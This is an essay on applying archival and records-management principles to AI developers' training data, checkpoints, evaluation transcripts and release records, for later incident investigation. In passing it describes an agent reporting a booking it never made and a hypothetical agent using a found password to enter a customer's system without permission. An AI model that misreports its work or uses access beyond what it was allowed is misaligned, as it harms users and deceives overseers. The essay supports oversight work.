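# Preserving AI developers' training and evaluation records under archival principles

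## What AI developers record and what archivists do

Companies that develop AI produce many files, including training data, the code and settings of each training run, saved copies of the model, test logs, conversations with users, and the messages in which staff made decisions. These files are the main evidence of how a model came to behave as it does. If the model causes harm, a regulator, a court or the company itself may want that evidence months or years afterwards, when the people who did the work may have left and routine clean-ups may have erased some of what they wrote. After the AI incidents of July 2026, gaps in the records limited what investigators could establish. Archivists and records managers have long experience of keeping evidence usable, and their principles bear on whether an investigator who arrives a year after an incident would find what is needed.

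AI developers and archivists both speak of records. A record is information that someone keeps as evidence of an activity, together with the context that a later reader needs to understand it. ISO's international standard, *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016), covers records of any structure or form, so a file on a computing cluster can be a record just as a signed contract can. According to ISO, records differ from other useful information in their role as evidence and their reliance on metadata, the descriptive information that preserves context. A table of test scores proves very little unless the reader can tell which model produced them, on which test and when. Deciding whether to trust the table requires separate criteria.

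### The records of one model, from data to retirement

The strongest AI models are available only through their developers' services, and even developers who publish a model usually withhold the data and code used to make it. Apertus 1.5, a language model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, is an exception. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe how they made it, including the mishaps. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Apertus 1.5 comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Developers divide the work of making a model into stages in different ways. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, counts any identifiable step that substantively changes the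 model as a stage.

**Data collection.** For each source of training data, the Apertus team reviewed the data's origin, revision and publisher's licence, and recorded its final decisions in a public spreadsheet. The team also left out web pages whose owners had opted out of automated collection. For one large collection of web pages with images, the team used a list of excluded domains, which removed about 2% of the material. Using a list of admitted domains instead would have removed about 96%. Nobody could reconstruct that choice from the finished dataset alone. Some image datasets gave only the address of a hosting service, so the team could not apply the filter, and it recorded this. Without that record, an investigator would have to guess whether the filter had been applied.

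Before each stage of training, the team froze its list of datasets. The order of training documents depends on the whole list, so changing it midway would silently repeat some documents and skip others. With the frozen list and the sampling plan, someone could in principle work out later which documents the model had been trained on by a given point.

During pretraining, a model learns from an enormous volume of text and, in the case of Apertus 1.5, also from images and sound. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, in addition to what its predecessor had already learned. Launch scripts and configuration files set the options for a run, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model's parameters. The training software logs the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, and engineers monitor it as a curve. At intervals the software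 also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at that point. Engineers use checkpoints to resume training after a failure, and an investigator could use them to find out when a behaviour first appeared.

Even a careful public project can lose track of this material. Xu and colleagues discarded their first run of the smaller model. Its learning rate was too high, and its training text lacked the better English web pages, the mathematics and the code, because staff had spread the data across personal working directories and nobody had made a single list of the files. The loss on text eventually recovered but the test results did not, so anyone who had kept only the loss curve would have missed the damage. Later, automatic deletion rules on the cluster erased parts of the processed data mid-project. The team could regenerate every dataset from the script that had prepared it, but this works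 only while the source data still exists, and it cannot recover a deleted log of what happened during a run.

After pretraining, developers teach the model to behave as an assistant. The Apertus team first trained its model on 3.7 million text examples, along with images and speech. Other developers' models, including Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, generated some of the reasoning in those examples, so the data's provenance (who or what created it and who has held it since) extends outside the project. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage leaves records of the tasks, attempts and scores, as well as the scoring code and further checkpoints.

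A final checkpoint combines the effects of all these steps, so an investigator needs a checkpoint from each step to learn which one introduced a fault. Some developers keep and publish these checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model whose developers released checkpoints from every major stage, including reinforcement learning, along with the configurations, data mixtures and evaluation protocols.

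Like many current models, Apertus 1.5 can write out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. The Apertus team enclosed this reasoning in a pair of markers and made sure the markers survive when software turns the model's output back into ordinary text, so that other programs can find the reasoning. During development, the markers had two spellings, and different programs looked for different ones. A logging program that looked for the wrong spelling could drop the chain of thought from the record without anyone deciding to discard it.

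An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, before or after release. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and adapting to what each tool returns. The agent works inside a test environment, a set of programs, files and accounts that stands in for the real setting, such as a mock airline booking system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial. It defines the transcript as the complete record of a trial, including the model's outputs, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results, and the outcome as the state of the environment when the trial ends. OpenAI's *Trace grading* uses "trace" for much the same log as the transcript.

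An agent may write that it has booked a flight while the booking database holds no reservation, so an investigator needs the outcome as well as the transcript. Scores are weaker evidence than either. Anthropic reports that in one test its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, and the test marked this as a failure. The score must also come from the right copy of the model. When the Apertus team converted checkpoints for testing, the conversion software silently dropped a setting, and the converted copies did worse than the originals.

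Rerunning a test can show what a model tends to do, but it cannot replace the stored transcript as a record of what the model did on a particular day, because models vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, for example, will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

The important records of a decision to release a model are mostly ordinary office documents: the summary of test results that managers read, the approval, any objections, and the emails and chat messages in which staff argued over whether the model was ready. The technical files seldom contain the reasons for the decision. If a company knew of a fault and released the model anyway, the evidence that it knew is probably in a message thread.

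A developer's public release cannot replace its internal records. Under the criteria in *What Carries Forward?*, a developer earns credit for releasing training code even if its own staff ran different code. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), on the training of a 120-billion-parameter model, distinguishes published material from internal records. The published parameters identify the model and the published code lets others repeat the process, but only the internal logs, checkpoints and session records establish how the developers actually produced the model.

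**Deployment and retirement.** Once a model is in use, the company's servers can log what users ask, what the model answers and which tools it calls. The log also needs to include each request's settings, because the same version can behave differently under different settings. In Apertus 1.5, for example, the user's software turns written-out reasoning on or off for each request, and the model receives a short default instruction if the software supplies none. When the company retires a model, it decides whether to keep the parameters, the logs and the software that can still run it. These records may still be needed if a later model was built from the retired one. Apertus 1.5 began from the finished checkpoints of Apertus 1.0, so anyone investigating a fault in the newer model might need the records of the older one.

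### Records managers and archivists

Records managers and archivists both look after material of this sort, though usually in other industries. While an organisation is using its records, records managers decide where staff file them, who may open them, and when the organisation may destroy them. Archivists select the records of lasting value and preserve them. *AI in Archival Science* (Shinde, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses similar definitions from the InterPARES research project, which describe records management as aimed at efficiency and economy in making, using and disposing of records, and archival science as the knowledge behind acquiring, authenticating, preserving, giving access to and appraising them (deciding which are worth keeping, and for how long). In an AI company, a records manager would make sure that every evaluation transcript is stored in a known place with the model's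 version attached. An archivist would decide which transcripts the company should keep permanently and make sure people can still read them in twenty years.

The division between archivists and records managers is more recent than it appears. *Archivists and Records Managers in the Information Age* (Dollar, 1993) traces both kinds of work back to the ancient Near East, where the keepers of a royal palace at Mari classified some 20,000 clay tablets for easy retrieval. In the United States, archivists revived records management in the 1940s, when the mass of government paper overwhelmed the new National Archives and its staff began to advise agencies on files still in use. The two professions then separated as records managers focused on saving money. In 1947, the government set up a commission under former president Herbert Hoover, whose staff reported that hundreds of millions of dollars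 were being wasted on unnecessary records. Over the following decades, records managers concentrated on reducing this expense. Dollar calls disposal without regard to lasting value the "darker side" of the profession. An AI developer with high storage costs could also be tempted to delete records without considering their lasting value.

The life cycle is the older of the two main models of this work, and grew from a 1940 paper by Philip Brooks of the US National Archives. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *life cycle* describes a common version with four stages. Somebody creates a record; the office that created it uses it often; the record becomes semi-active, when the office needs it only occasionally and may send it to a storage centre; and finally an archive takes it in if it has lasting value. Reviews at the end of the second and third stages determine whether the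 record is destroyed, and only about 5% of records reach the archive. Responsibility passes from the creators to the records manager and then to the archivist, which gives each person a clear duty but means the archivist becomes involved only at the end.

The delay does little harm to paper records but can be fatal to digital data, as the Canadian archivist Jay Atherton saw in the mid-1980s. Users alter digital data continually, so its creation has no clear end. Atherton's *From Life Cycle to Continuum* concluded that archivists must be involved before the data exists and must build the rules for keeping it into the system itself. Frank Upward and colleagues at Monash University in Australia developed the records continuum model along related lines in the 1990s. Reed's *Reading the Records Continuum* explains the model's four dimensions. To *create* is to act and leave a trace of the act.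 To *capture* is to fix that trace with enough context for others to rely on it. To *organise* is to bring it under rules that serve the whole organisation over time. To *pluralise* is to make it usable by outsiders such as courts and historians. Reed stresses that a record exists in all four dimensions at once. Its outside uses therefore matter from the first moment. The same approach applies "whether records are kept for a split second or a millennium", as Upward writes in *Structuring the Records Continuum Part One*.

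An agent's run creates a transcript. The testing software captures it if it saves the text along with the model version, the task and the time. Company-wide rules organise it among thousands of others, and a regulator who reads it a year later is one of the outsiders covered by the last dimension. Under the life-cycle model, nobody needs to consider that regulator until late in the process, but under the continuum model the engineer who designs the testing software has to, because context that the software fails to save may be impossible to recover. The lost Apertus data supports the second view, because the automatic rules took effect while the team was still using the files, long before any archivist would have been involved. The choice between the models is less stark in daily work, however. For *Continuum, continuity, continuum actions*, Frings-Hessami (2021) interviewed eight archivists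 in a Swiss canton, all of whom worked within a life-cycle framework. Some nevertheless took small steps in the spirit of the continuum to get records created and preserved for later users.

### The corporate archive

Some companies employ their own archivists. According to the Society of American Archivists' *corporate archives*, the practice grew partly from the work of historians who found business records hard to collect and set out to persuade large companies to preserve their own. *What are business archives*, from Britain's National Archives, defines a business archive as the records a business selects for permanent preservation, for their historical value or as evidence of its functions and responsibilities. The term also covers the department that looks after them. According to The National Archives' *Options for managing business archives*, that department may have several qualified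 archivists or only one, and a company that does not want to run its own can lend or give its records to an outside archive or pay one to manage them.

Atherton observed that much of the use of a corporate archive usually comes from the organisation's own staff, who are looking for a precedent or the background to a current policy. The manager of the oil company BP's archive says in Managing Business Archives' *Business Benefits (Including Case Studies)* that the archive often supplies the legal team with old sales and marketing material when someone infringes a trademark. Such an archive already finds old evidence for the company and can explain where it came from, which is much of what an accident investigator would need.

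AI developers have had little guidance on applying archival principles to the records of their models. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the literature on archives and AI and found that most of it concerned using AI to help archivists. It listed applying recordkeeping principles to AI's own data and processes among the directions for future work. A corporate archive would solve only part of the problem, because it takes in only the small share of records that somebody has already judged worth keeping permanently. A year after an incident, most of the relevant transcripts, logs and messages would still be with the teams that made them, if they existed at all. Their survival would depend on how those teams and the company's records managers had treated them.

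## What makes a log trustworthy as evidence

Before relying on a log as evidence, even one that has survived for a year, an investigator has to work out which activity produced it, whether the software recorded what really happened, whether the log belongs to the model in question and whether anyone has changed it since. Archivists treat these as separate questions because a log can pass most of the checks and still fail an important one.

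### What counts as a record

ISO defines a record as information kept as evidence, where evidence means documentation of a transaction. A transaction is the smallest unit of a work process, an exchange between two or more participants or systems. An AI agent's query to a database and the database's reply therefore count as a transaction, even though no person took part. ISO adds that someone must be able to show that the evidence arose in the normal course of business and that it is complete and inviolate.

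ISO's definition depends on why people keep something, which makes it hard to apply to a particular file. InterPARES, a long-running international research project on keeping digital records authentic, developed a more detailed test. Its director, Luciana Duranti of the University of British Columbia, and Kenneth Thibodeau of the US National Archives set out this test in *The Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Environments* (2006). They begin from the traditional archival definition of a record as a document that someone makes or receives in the course of a practical activity and sets aside for action or reference. The document's relationship to that activity makes it a record, whatever its content or appearance.

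In its first phase, InterPARES looked for six characteristics in an electronic record:

- a fixed form, so that software can show it as it looked when someone first set it aside
- content that does not change
- explicit links to other records, for example through a shared identifier
- an identifiable administrative context
- an author, an addressee and a writer
- an action that the record is part of or supports

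An agent's transcript can meet most of these requirements if the testing software saves it with a run number, a date and the name of the test. The roles assigned to persons are harder to apply. In this scheme, the company that issues the transcript as its own record is the author, although a model generated most of the words.

Duranti (2007) reports in *The InterPARES 2 Project (2002–2007)* that the first phase of the research found that most systems that should have contained records did not, because their contents lacked a fixed form and stable content. The systems that did contain records had bad ones, mainly because nobody could identify their context and relationships. That research dealt with office databases and document systems around 2000. Logs that engineers design for immediate debugging may well lack context too, since the engineers already know it and have little reason to write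 it down.

Several things in an AI company look like records but may not be, and the word "data" adds to the confusion. Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Trusted Data Forever* that archivists use it for the smallest meaningful unit of information in a record, while AI specialists use it for any arrangement of information, whatever its size. An engineer who tells an investigator that the company has kept all its data may be thinking only of the training set. To an archivist, the number 62 in a results table is data, and the table can be a record if someone has set it aside with its context.

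A log file seldom corresponds to exactly one record. Duranti (2005) points out that a computer file can hold many records and that a record can span many files. A single server log may hold fragments of thousands of conversations, while one agent's run may leave traces in the logs of the testing software, the web browser and the database. Before these traces can serve as a record of the run, someone has to link them and stop the system from overwriting them.

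A backup is a copy of a whole system that lets staff restore it after a failure. It may contain the only surviving copy of an important transcript, but companies usually arrange backups by machine and date and periodically overwrite the old ones. A records system, as ISO defines it, captures and manages records and gives people access to them over time, which backups are not designed to do.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. It is a record of what the company told the public. Duranti (1997), in *The Archival Bond*, notes that in law, evidence is a relationship between a fact to be proven and the fact that proves it. A system card is good proof that the company published a certain score on a certain date, but much weaker proof that the test produced that score, because staff selected and wrote up the results afterwards.

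### Reliability, authenticity, integrity and usability

ISO expects organisations to protect the reliability, authenticity, integrity and usability of their records. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* defines these four qualities. A reliable record fully and accurately represents the facts it covers. An authentic record is what it purports to be, and comes from the person who claims to have created it. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. A usable record is one that people can locate, retrieve, present and interpret.

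Suppose a company tests an agent on office tasks and its testing software saves a transcript of each run. Any one of the qualities could fail while the other three hold:

- *Reliability.* The software writes "email sent" as soon as the agent issues the command, without waiting for the mail server's reply. The server rejected some of the emails. The transcript comes from the right model, nobody has altered it and anyone can read it, but it is wrong.
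- *Authenticity.* The software logs everything correctly, but an engineer files the transcripts of an earlier checkpoint in the released model's folder. Each is an accurate and complete account of a run, but of a different model's run.
- *Integrity.* A storage program shortens long transcripts and discards the final steps. What remains is true and correctly labelled. Deliberate editing does the same kind of damage, and altered transcripts were among the problems in the OpenAI case of 2026.
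- *Usability.* The company holds accurate, correctly labelled and complete transcripts, but it has encrypted them and lost the key.

People often confuse reliability with authenticity, and Duranti argues in *Reliability and Authenticity* that this leads them to protect the wrong thing. In Duranti's account, a record's reliability depends only on the completeness of its form, such as whether it has a date and a signature, and on control over the procedure that created it. Readers need to know that the record was made under controlled circumstances, soon after the event, by a competent person with a duty or a direct interest to be accurate. Later precautions cannot make an unreliable record reliable. An electronic seal or time stamp can show that a message has not changed, but not that it is true. Hash chains and digital signatures help expose tampering, but they would protect the false "email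 sent" line just as well as a true one.

When Duranti was writing in the 1990s, organisations were investing in seals and time stamps while their staff produced "the sloppiest records creation ever in the history of record making". The remedy was to control how people made records. A well-controlled procedure can make a copy more reliable than its original. In Roman municipalities, officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and the registers carried more weight than the agreements. An AI developer could similarly have a second team check each results table against the transcripts before entering it in a central register.

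Under the InterPARES definition, an electronic record has integrity if it is essentially complete and uncorrupted, meaning that the message it is meant to communicate is unaltered. Converting a transcript to a newer file format may therefore change almost every bit without harming its integrity. A program that compares digital fingerprints of the old and new files would still report a mismatch, so the company needs to document the conversion.

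Archival sources define the terms for trustworthiness differently. Ohio State University Libraries list a record's timely creation by someone with direct knowledge under authenticity, while Duranti treats it as part of reliability. Definitions of "accuracy" differ even within InterPARES. The InterPARES 3 Project's *Intellectual Framework* (2008) defines it as the degree to which information is correct and free of error, but for Frontoni and colleagues a record is accurate if the data in it are unchanged and unchangeable. If a company tells an investigator that its logs are accurate, the investigator should ask which definition it is using.

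### Provenance, original order and the archival bond

The International Council on Archives, in a definition quoted by Michetti (2018), takes provenance to include the relationships between records and everyone who created, accumulated, maintained or used them, and the functions that made the records necessary. Engineers usually use the word more narrowly, for the history of one file or dataset. For an evaluation transcript, the archival definition would cover the team that ran the test, any outside evaluator who kept a copy, and the reason for the test. The reason affects how to read the result. Engineers looking for faults may choose tasks on which the model does badly, so a low score from them means less than the same score in a routine check before release.

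Archivists also try to preserve original order, the order in which the creators kept their records. Suppose a team runs the same safety test five times in a week and reports only the last result. The run folders, in sequence, show the four earlier attempts and what the team changed between them. If someone later sorts the transcripts by topic and deletes the folders, the evidence of repeated attempts may be lost even though every transcript survives.

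The archival bond is the network of relationships between a record and the others from the same activity. According to Duranti, it forms when someone sets the record aside with those others, and it grows until the activity ends. Duranti regards the bond as part of the record itself, so a document without one is not yet a record. Identical documents can therefore be different records. If a safety team sends a results table to the release committee, the team's copy documents the result, and the committee's copy documents that the committee received it. Software that deletes duplicate files could remove the committee's copy, and with it the proof of what the committee knew.

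These relationships are harder to identify in digital systems because people freely copy and recombine files. Archivists are still adapting the concept of the archival bond, and *Many-to-Many* (Valacchi, 2026) examines how the bond persists and changes as archives lose their physical form.

### Describing holdings when the organisation keeps changing

Archivists at large archives usually describe the creator first, then each series (a group of records that the same activity produced), and then the items in the series. In an AI company, the creator might be an evaluation team, the series might be its transcripts of one test, and an item would be a single transcript. The series description contains much of what a reader needs to understand each item, so archivists don't have to repeat that information for every transcript.

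The traditional method gathers everything from one creator into a single record group. This works badly when organisations keep changing. *The Record Group Concept* (Scott, 1966) showed the problem using Australian government files. Four departments in turn had kept one series of correspondence between 1903 and 1938. Placing the series with the last of them, the Department of the Interior, would attribute letters from 1903 to a department founded in 1932. Dividing it among the four would break up the original order. Scott and two colleagues later pointed out that one of the changes of department took place on 14 November 1916, and asked how anyone could divide the file register for that year.

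In 1964 the Commonwealth Archives Office in Canberra replaced record groups with series as the basic unit for arranging its holdings. It gave each series a number and recorded its links to every agency that had created or controlled it. Scott's entry for the 1903–38 correspondence lists the four departments that created the files and five others that had since taken charge of parts of them. It also lists earlier and later series and the indexes needed to find a file. *Archives and Administrative Change*, by Scott, Smith and Finlay, reports that 27% of some 2,000 series had more than one creating agency in 1974, and that the share was 35% in a later count of 6,500 series. About 60% of agencies had at least one such series.

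AI developers also rename, merge and divide teams. Under the Australian system, an invented company's entry for one series of transcripts might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Series | Transcripts of the password test |
| Dates | March 2025 to the present |
| Created by | Safety Evaluations team, to January 2026; Model Testing group, since January 2026 |
| Now held by | Model Testing group; Infrastructure team (2025 transcripts only) |
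| Order | By run number |
| Related series | Test environment images; grader versions; release committee papers |

When the company reorganises again, someone adds a line to the entry and the transcripts stay where they are. The Commonwealth Archives Office also registered series still in use in government agencies. An AI developer would likewise need to register the transcripts and logs its teams are still using.

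The International Council on Archives has since extended this approach in its Records in Contexts model, which treats records, people, organisations and activities as separate entities and describes the relationships among them as a network. One record can therefore have several creators, which would be necessary for an evaluation that a developer and an outside laboratory run together. Michetti argues that the Resource Description Framework, a standard way of writing relationships as short statements that computers can process, makes it possible to represent provenance in far more detail than before. A developer could store statements such as "run 4417 used checkpoint 12" and "the Model Testing group carried out run 4417". Software can generate many of these statements during the work.

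### A score of 62%

Suppose an AI agent finds a password in a file and uses it to enter a customer's system without permission. An investigator learns that the developer once ran a relevant test, but the only surviving record is a spreadsheet cell containing "62%". The investigator can conclude only that someone recorded a percentage, and cannot tell whether a high number is good or bad. Suppose further records then turn up, one at a time.

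The checkpoint identifier ties the score to one saved copy of the model. If the company released that copy, the score applies to the model in the customer's system. If it released a later copy, further training may have changed the model's behaviour, so the score is only indirect evidence. If the company still has the checkpoint, the investigator can test it again.

The prompt, meaning the instructions the agent received, shows what the test was about. The agent was told to repair a program and not to use any passwords it came across, so the test bears directly on the incident. The investigator can also compare the prompt with the instructions in the company's product. If the prohibition was only in the test prompt, the agent may well have behaved worse in use than in the test.

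The version of the test software identifies the code that presented the tasks, passed the agent's commands to its tools and added up the results. This version contained 200 tasks, so if the software scored each task once, 62% is 124 tasks. The 95% margin of sampling error is then 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 7 percentage points either way. The investigator can also look up known faults in that version. If that version stopped every run after 30 steps, the test would have missed an agent that turned to the password at step 40.

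The sampling settings control how the model chooses each token, including how much randomness it uses, and how many attempts it makes at each task. In this test, it made five. The investigator can now repeat the test under the same conditions and check whether the product used similar settings. It is still unclear how the software turned the five attempts into one result.

The environment image is a frozen copy of the test environment. The investigator runs it and finds that the password was present and valid in all 200 tasks, so the agent could have broken the rule in every one. If the password had been missing from 40 tasks, the agent would have obeyed the rule in those tasks only because it had no way to break it.

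The grader is the program or model that judged the results. Under its rules, the score was the share of tasks in which the agent used the password at least once in five attempts, so a higher score was worse. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of a violation, then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.62, and *p* was about 18%. With the same score, *p* would have been about 9% if the score were the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed all five times, and 62% if it were the share of all attempts that broke the rule. If the grader was a model, the investigator also needs its version and instructions, and some transcripts to check its judgements against.

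The approval record shows who at the company saw the score, when they saw it and what they decided. Managers who took 62% for a pass rate misunderstood the test. If they understood it and approved the release on condition that engineers blocked the agent's access to stored passwords, the investigator then needs to find out whether the engineers did so. If the managers signed the approval before the test finished, they cannot have relied on its final result.

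These records would probably come from a model store, a code repository, a spreadsheet and a committee's mailbox. The records could all survive and still be of little use if nothing tied them to the same run. Including the same run number in every record is a simple way to preserve the archival bond.

### Lineage tools, model documentation and paradata

Lineage and experiment-tracking tools such as MLflow can already capture much of this. They can log a run's settings, code version, results and output files, and link a finished model to the run that produced it. By Duranti's criteria this is a good basis for reliability, because a fixed procedure creates the record during the event. However, these tools are designed to help engineers compare and repeat experiments. They log what a team has set them up to log, and users can often delete old runs. In the password example, a well-configured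 tool might preserve everything except the approval decision, which managers would have made by email or in a meeting.

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, explain why and how a dataset was created. Both help a reader interpret the model or dataset, much as an archivist's description helps a reader interpret a series of records. But like system cards, they usually contain only what the developer chose to publish.

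Even this descriptive information is often sparse. In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) compared pretraining datasets with archives and found that most have little or no metadata about context or provenance. Their examples show how this could mislead an investigator. OpenAI published a list of the most common web domains in WebText, the dataset it used to train GPT-2, but never released the dataset. Others built a replica, OpenWebText, which developers used to train further models. Anyone who studied the replica to explain GPT-2's behaviour would be examining a dataset with a different provenance. The makers of another dataset, Dolma, plan to revise it as people ask them to remove personal information, so the name alone does not identify the exact text a model was trained on.

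Archivists have a broader term, paradata, for documentation of how someone carried out a process. RIMPA's *Responsible Use of AI in Archives* (2025), a notice from a records managers' association, describes paradata as structured information about the methods, processes, technologies and people involved in creating and managing records. RIMPA recommends it to archivists who use AI, so that later readers can see who used a tool, why, how and with what results. The same information would help an investigator. In the password example, the paradata for the score include the sampling settings, the grader's rules and the name of the person who chose them. A lineage tool may not log that name. RIMPA also advises archivists to document an AI system throughout its life, whereas a developer may write a model card only once, at release.

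Official guidance on AI systems' records is at an early stage. In March 2026, ISO registered a project to write a technical specification on records management and AI that is meant to cover records that AI generates and records associated with AI.

### Hard cases

A model's weights (its parameters) don't describe an event, but Duranti and Thibodeau allow for forward-looking records, such as a musical score, which gives instructions for later performances. A checkpoint fits this description reasonably well because engineers set it aside, its content is fixed, and software uses it to produce the model's behaviour. Weights that training is still changing do not qualify, since Duranti and Thibodeau exclude any stored document that new input can modify. A checkpoint is strong evidence of what the company ran, but it is weak evidence of what anyone intended, because nobody at the company chose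 the individual weights the way a composer chooses notes.

A checkpoint also contains no record of particular conversations. Duranti and Thibodeau discuss the artist Myron Krueger, whose software projected shapes that responded to viewers' movements. The stored program determined which shapes could appear, but only a recording could preserve what a given audience saw. Similarly, an investigator needs the transcript as well as the weights.

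Keeping the means of reproducing a record is sometimes enough. Duranti and Thibodeau describe medieval notaries who noted only the particulars of each transaction and kept the standard wording in a separate book. If someone needed the full document, even generations later, a notary could combine the two. Testing software can similarly store a prompt template once and the details of each task separately. It can then rebuild the exact prompt as long as the company has kept the right version of the template. This does not work for the model's answers, which vary from run to run.

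If the testing software captures a model's chain of thought as the model generates it, the company has an authentic record of that text. The record can establish that the model wrote about using the password before using it. It is a less reliable guide to why the model used the password, because written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the outcome. Under Duranti's test, a human report is more credible when its writer had a duty to be accurate or an interest in being accurate, but this test doesn't obviously apply to text that a model generates. The investigator should therefore compare the chain of thought with the agent's actions and the final state of the environment.

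A live dashboard might show how many requests a safety filter has blocked in the past hour. Duranti and Thibodeau examined a comparable system, VanMap, an electronic map of the City of Vancouver. Each update overwrote the old data, so nobody could reproduce a map that a user had seen earlier. They conclude that such a changing display is not a record, although a snapshot of it can be. That conclusion would not apply to a dashboard that kept all its past values. Duranti uses the term "bounded variability" when fixed rules limit how a display can change, so that the same query always gives the same result. If an engineer tells an investigator that the dashboard looked normal at 3 a.m., only a snapshot or the stored values can confirm it.

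Some creators object to such a strict definition. The makers of a digital atlas of Antarctica considered its contents to be records, but under the InterPARES criteria they were only "fluid data". Duranti reports that the project never settled the disagreement. The strict view seems safer for investigations, because nobody can examine a display that no longer exists, even if its makers considered it a record.

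A company with millions of transcripts may use another model to summarise them. The summary is a record of the summarising, with its own date, model version and instructions, but it is poor evidence of the original run. Duranti considers even a simple copy highly unreliable if the copyist ignored the original's form and did not date or attest the copy. A summary preserves less than a copy, and it may omit the one step that mattered or include a step that never happened. An investigator would need the original transcript to detect either error. But if managers read only the summary before approving a release, the summary is the best evidence of what they knew, and the company should keep it even if it is wrong.

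## Deciding what to keep, and for how long

A developer training a large model may save a checkpoint every hour for months, and the finished model may generate hundreds of millions of transcripts. Someone has to decide which of these files to keep and for how long, even if only by accepting a storage system's default deletion rule. Archivists have disagreed for about a century over who should make such decisions and on what grounds.

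### Three theories of appraisal

Hilary Jenkinson of Britain's Public Record Office, whose *Manual of Archive Administration* first appeared in 1922, thought that archivists should not select records. As Tschan explains in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (2002), Jenkinson trusted records because their creators had kept them for their own business, without considering what historians might want. He believed that an archivist who picked out the important ones would add personal judgement to impartial evidence. In his view, only the office that created the records could legitimately destroy them, and it should consider only its own practical needs. His "Golden Rule" was that an office should keep its papers complete and orderly enough for newcomers to carry on the work if an accident wiped out the entire staff.

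A training team that followed the Golden Rule would keep its code, launch settings, list of datasets, recent checkpoints and engineers' notes, since a replacement team would need them to continue the run. After the model's release, the team could delete most of the earlier checkpoints, and the archivist would not intervene. The rule is a good test of whether a team has documented its work. But as a guide to deletion, it assumes that staff don't think about how outsiders will use their records, and staff at a company that expects an investigation will almost inevitably think about this.

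Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives made selection the archivist's central task. According to Tschan, the federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its earlier history. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, Schellenberg (1956) argued that carefully destroying some records served scholarship, because the trivial ones would otherwise make the rest hard to find.

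Schellenberg divided the lasting value of records into two kinds. Records have evidential value if they show how an organisation was set up and how it worked. They have informational value if they contain information about the people, things and events the organisation dealt with. The term "evidential" is confusing because Schellenberg used it to describe what a record is evidence of, not how strong that evidence is. A vague memo about why managers approved a release would have evidential value even if it proved very little.

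Schellenberg would keep a training run's plan, the managers' approvals, the policies in force, the progress reports, and a small selection of detailed records showing both typical and unusual work. Schellenberg's *Evidential Values* (1956) gives the example of the Office of Price Administration, which controlled American prices and rationing during the Second World War. Its records staff kept less than 1% of the files on its main programmes, and Schellenberg believed these covered every aspect of the work.

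Schellenberg's *Informational Values* (1956) sets out three tests of informational value: whether the information is unique, in a usable form, and important. A final checkpoint and a list of training data would pass the test of uniqueness. The test of form is harder to pass, since Schellenberg marked down records that outsiders cannot use without expensive equipment, such as punch cards, and chemists' notebooks that only the chemists could understand. A trillion-parameter checkpoint also requires expensive equipment, and an engineer's terse run log is also hard for outsiders to understand. Schellenberg also advised against keeping records for technical specialists, who seemed unlikely to visit an archive. AI incident investigators are such specialists, so a developer that applied these tests unchanged would throw away some of the best evidence.

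Other parts of Schellenberg's advice apply well to AI developers' records. He noticed that the most important matters often have the least complete records, because people settle them in meetings or by telephone. He also wanted policy documents kept in their original order rather than pulled out to form a special collection, so a developer that copies its key safety documents into one folder should leave the originals where they were. When a historian at the Office of Price Administration proposed destroying files once someone had written a good narrative of their contents, Schellenberg objected that later readers need the evidence to reinterpret it.

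Terry Cook, who directed records disposal at the National Archives of Canada, thought that archivists could no longer begin with the records. In the mid-1980s, each of the archive's appraisers would have had to judge the equivalent of about two million books every three years, in paper records alone. Cook (1996), in *Building an Archives*, recommended macroappraisal. The archivist first works out what an organisation does, decides which functions matter most, and identifies the offices that carry them out. The archivist examines the records only after that, in a step that the Society of American Archivists calls microappraisal. Canada adopted the method in 1991, and according to Library and Archives Canada's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records*, its archivists still use an updated version.

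The functions in a training run include choosing data, responding to faults, testing for dangerous behaviour and deciding whether to continue. An archivist who considered the response to faults important would ask who handled it, and might find that engineers on night duty had recorded their decisions in a chat channel. That channel would rank near the top under macroappraisal, but low under Schellenberg's rule of thumb that records lose value further down the hierarchy. Starting from functions can also reveal that important records were never made. If the company considers release decisions important and finds that no one takes minutes of them, it can start taking minutes before an incident.

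Critics replied that macroappraisal only moves the judgement from records to functions. Tschan quotes Duranti's argument that archivists who choose by function are still choosing by content, because they assume that an important office produces important records. That seems right, but choosing by function is still worthwhile, because a company may have a few dozen functions that matter and hundreds of millions of files, and its staff can realistically discuss only the functions one by one.

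### What investigators need

To judge which functions and records matter, a developer needs some idea of what an investigator will ask for. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked backwards from the possible causes of an incident, which they define as an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. They group the causes as follows:

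- *System factors* are the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools).
- *Contextual factors* are the definition of the task, the tools, and the information that the agent used or needed.
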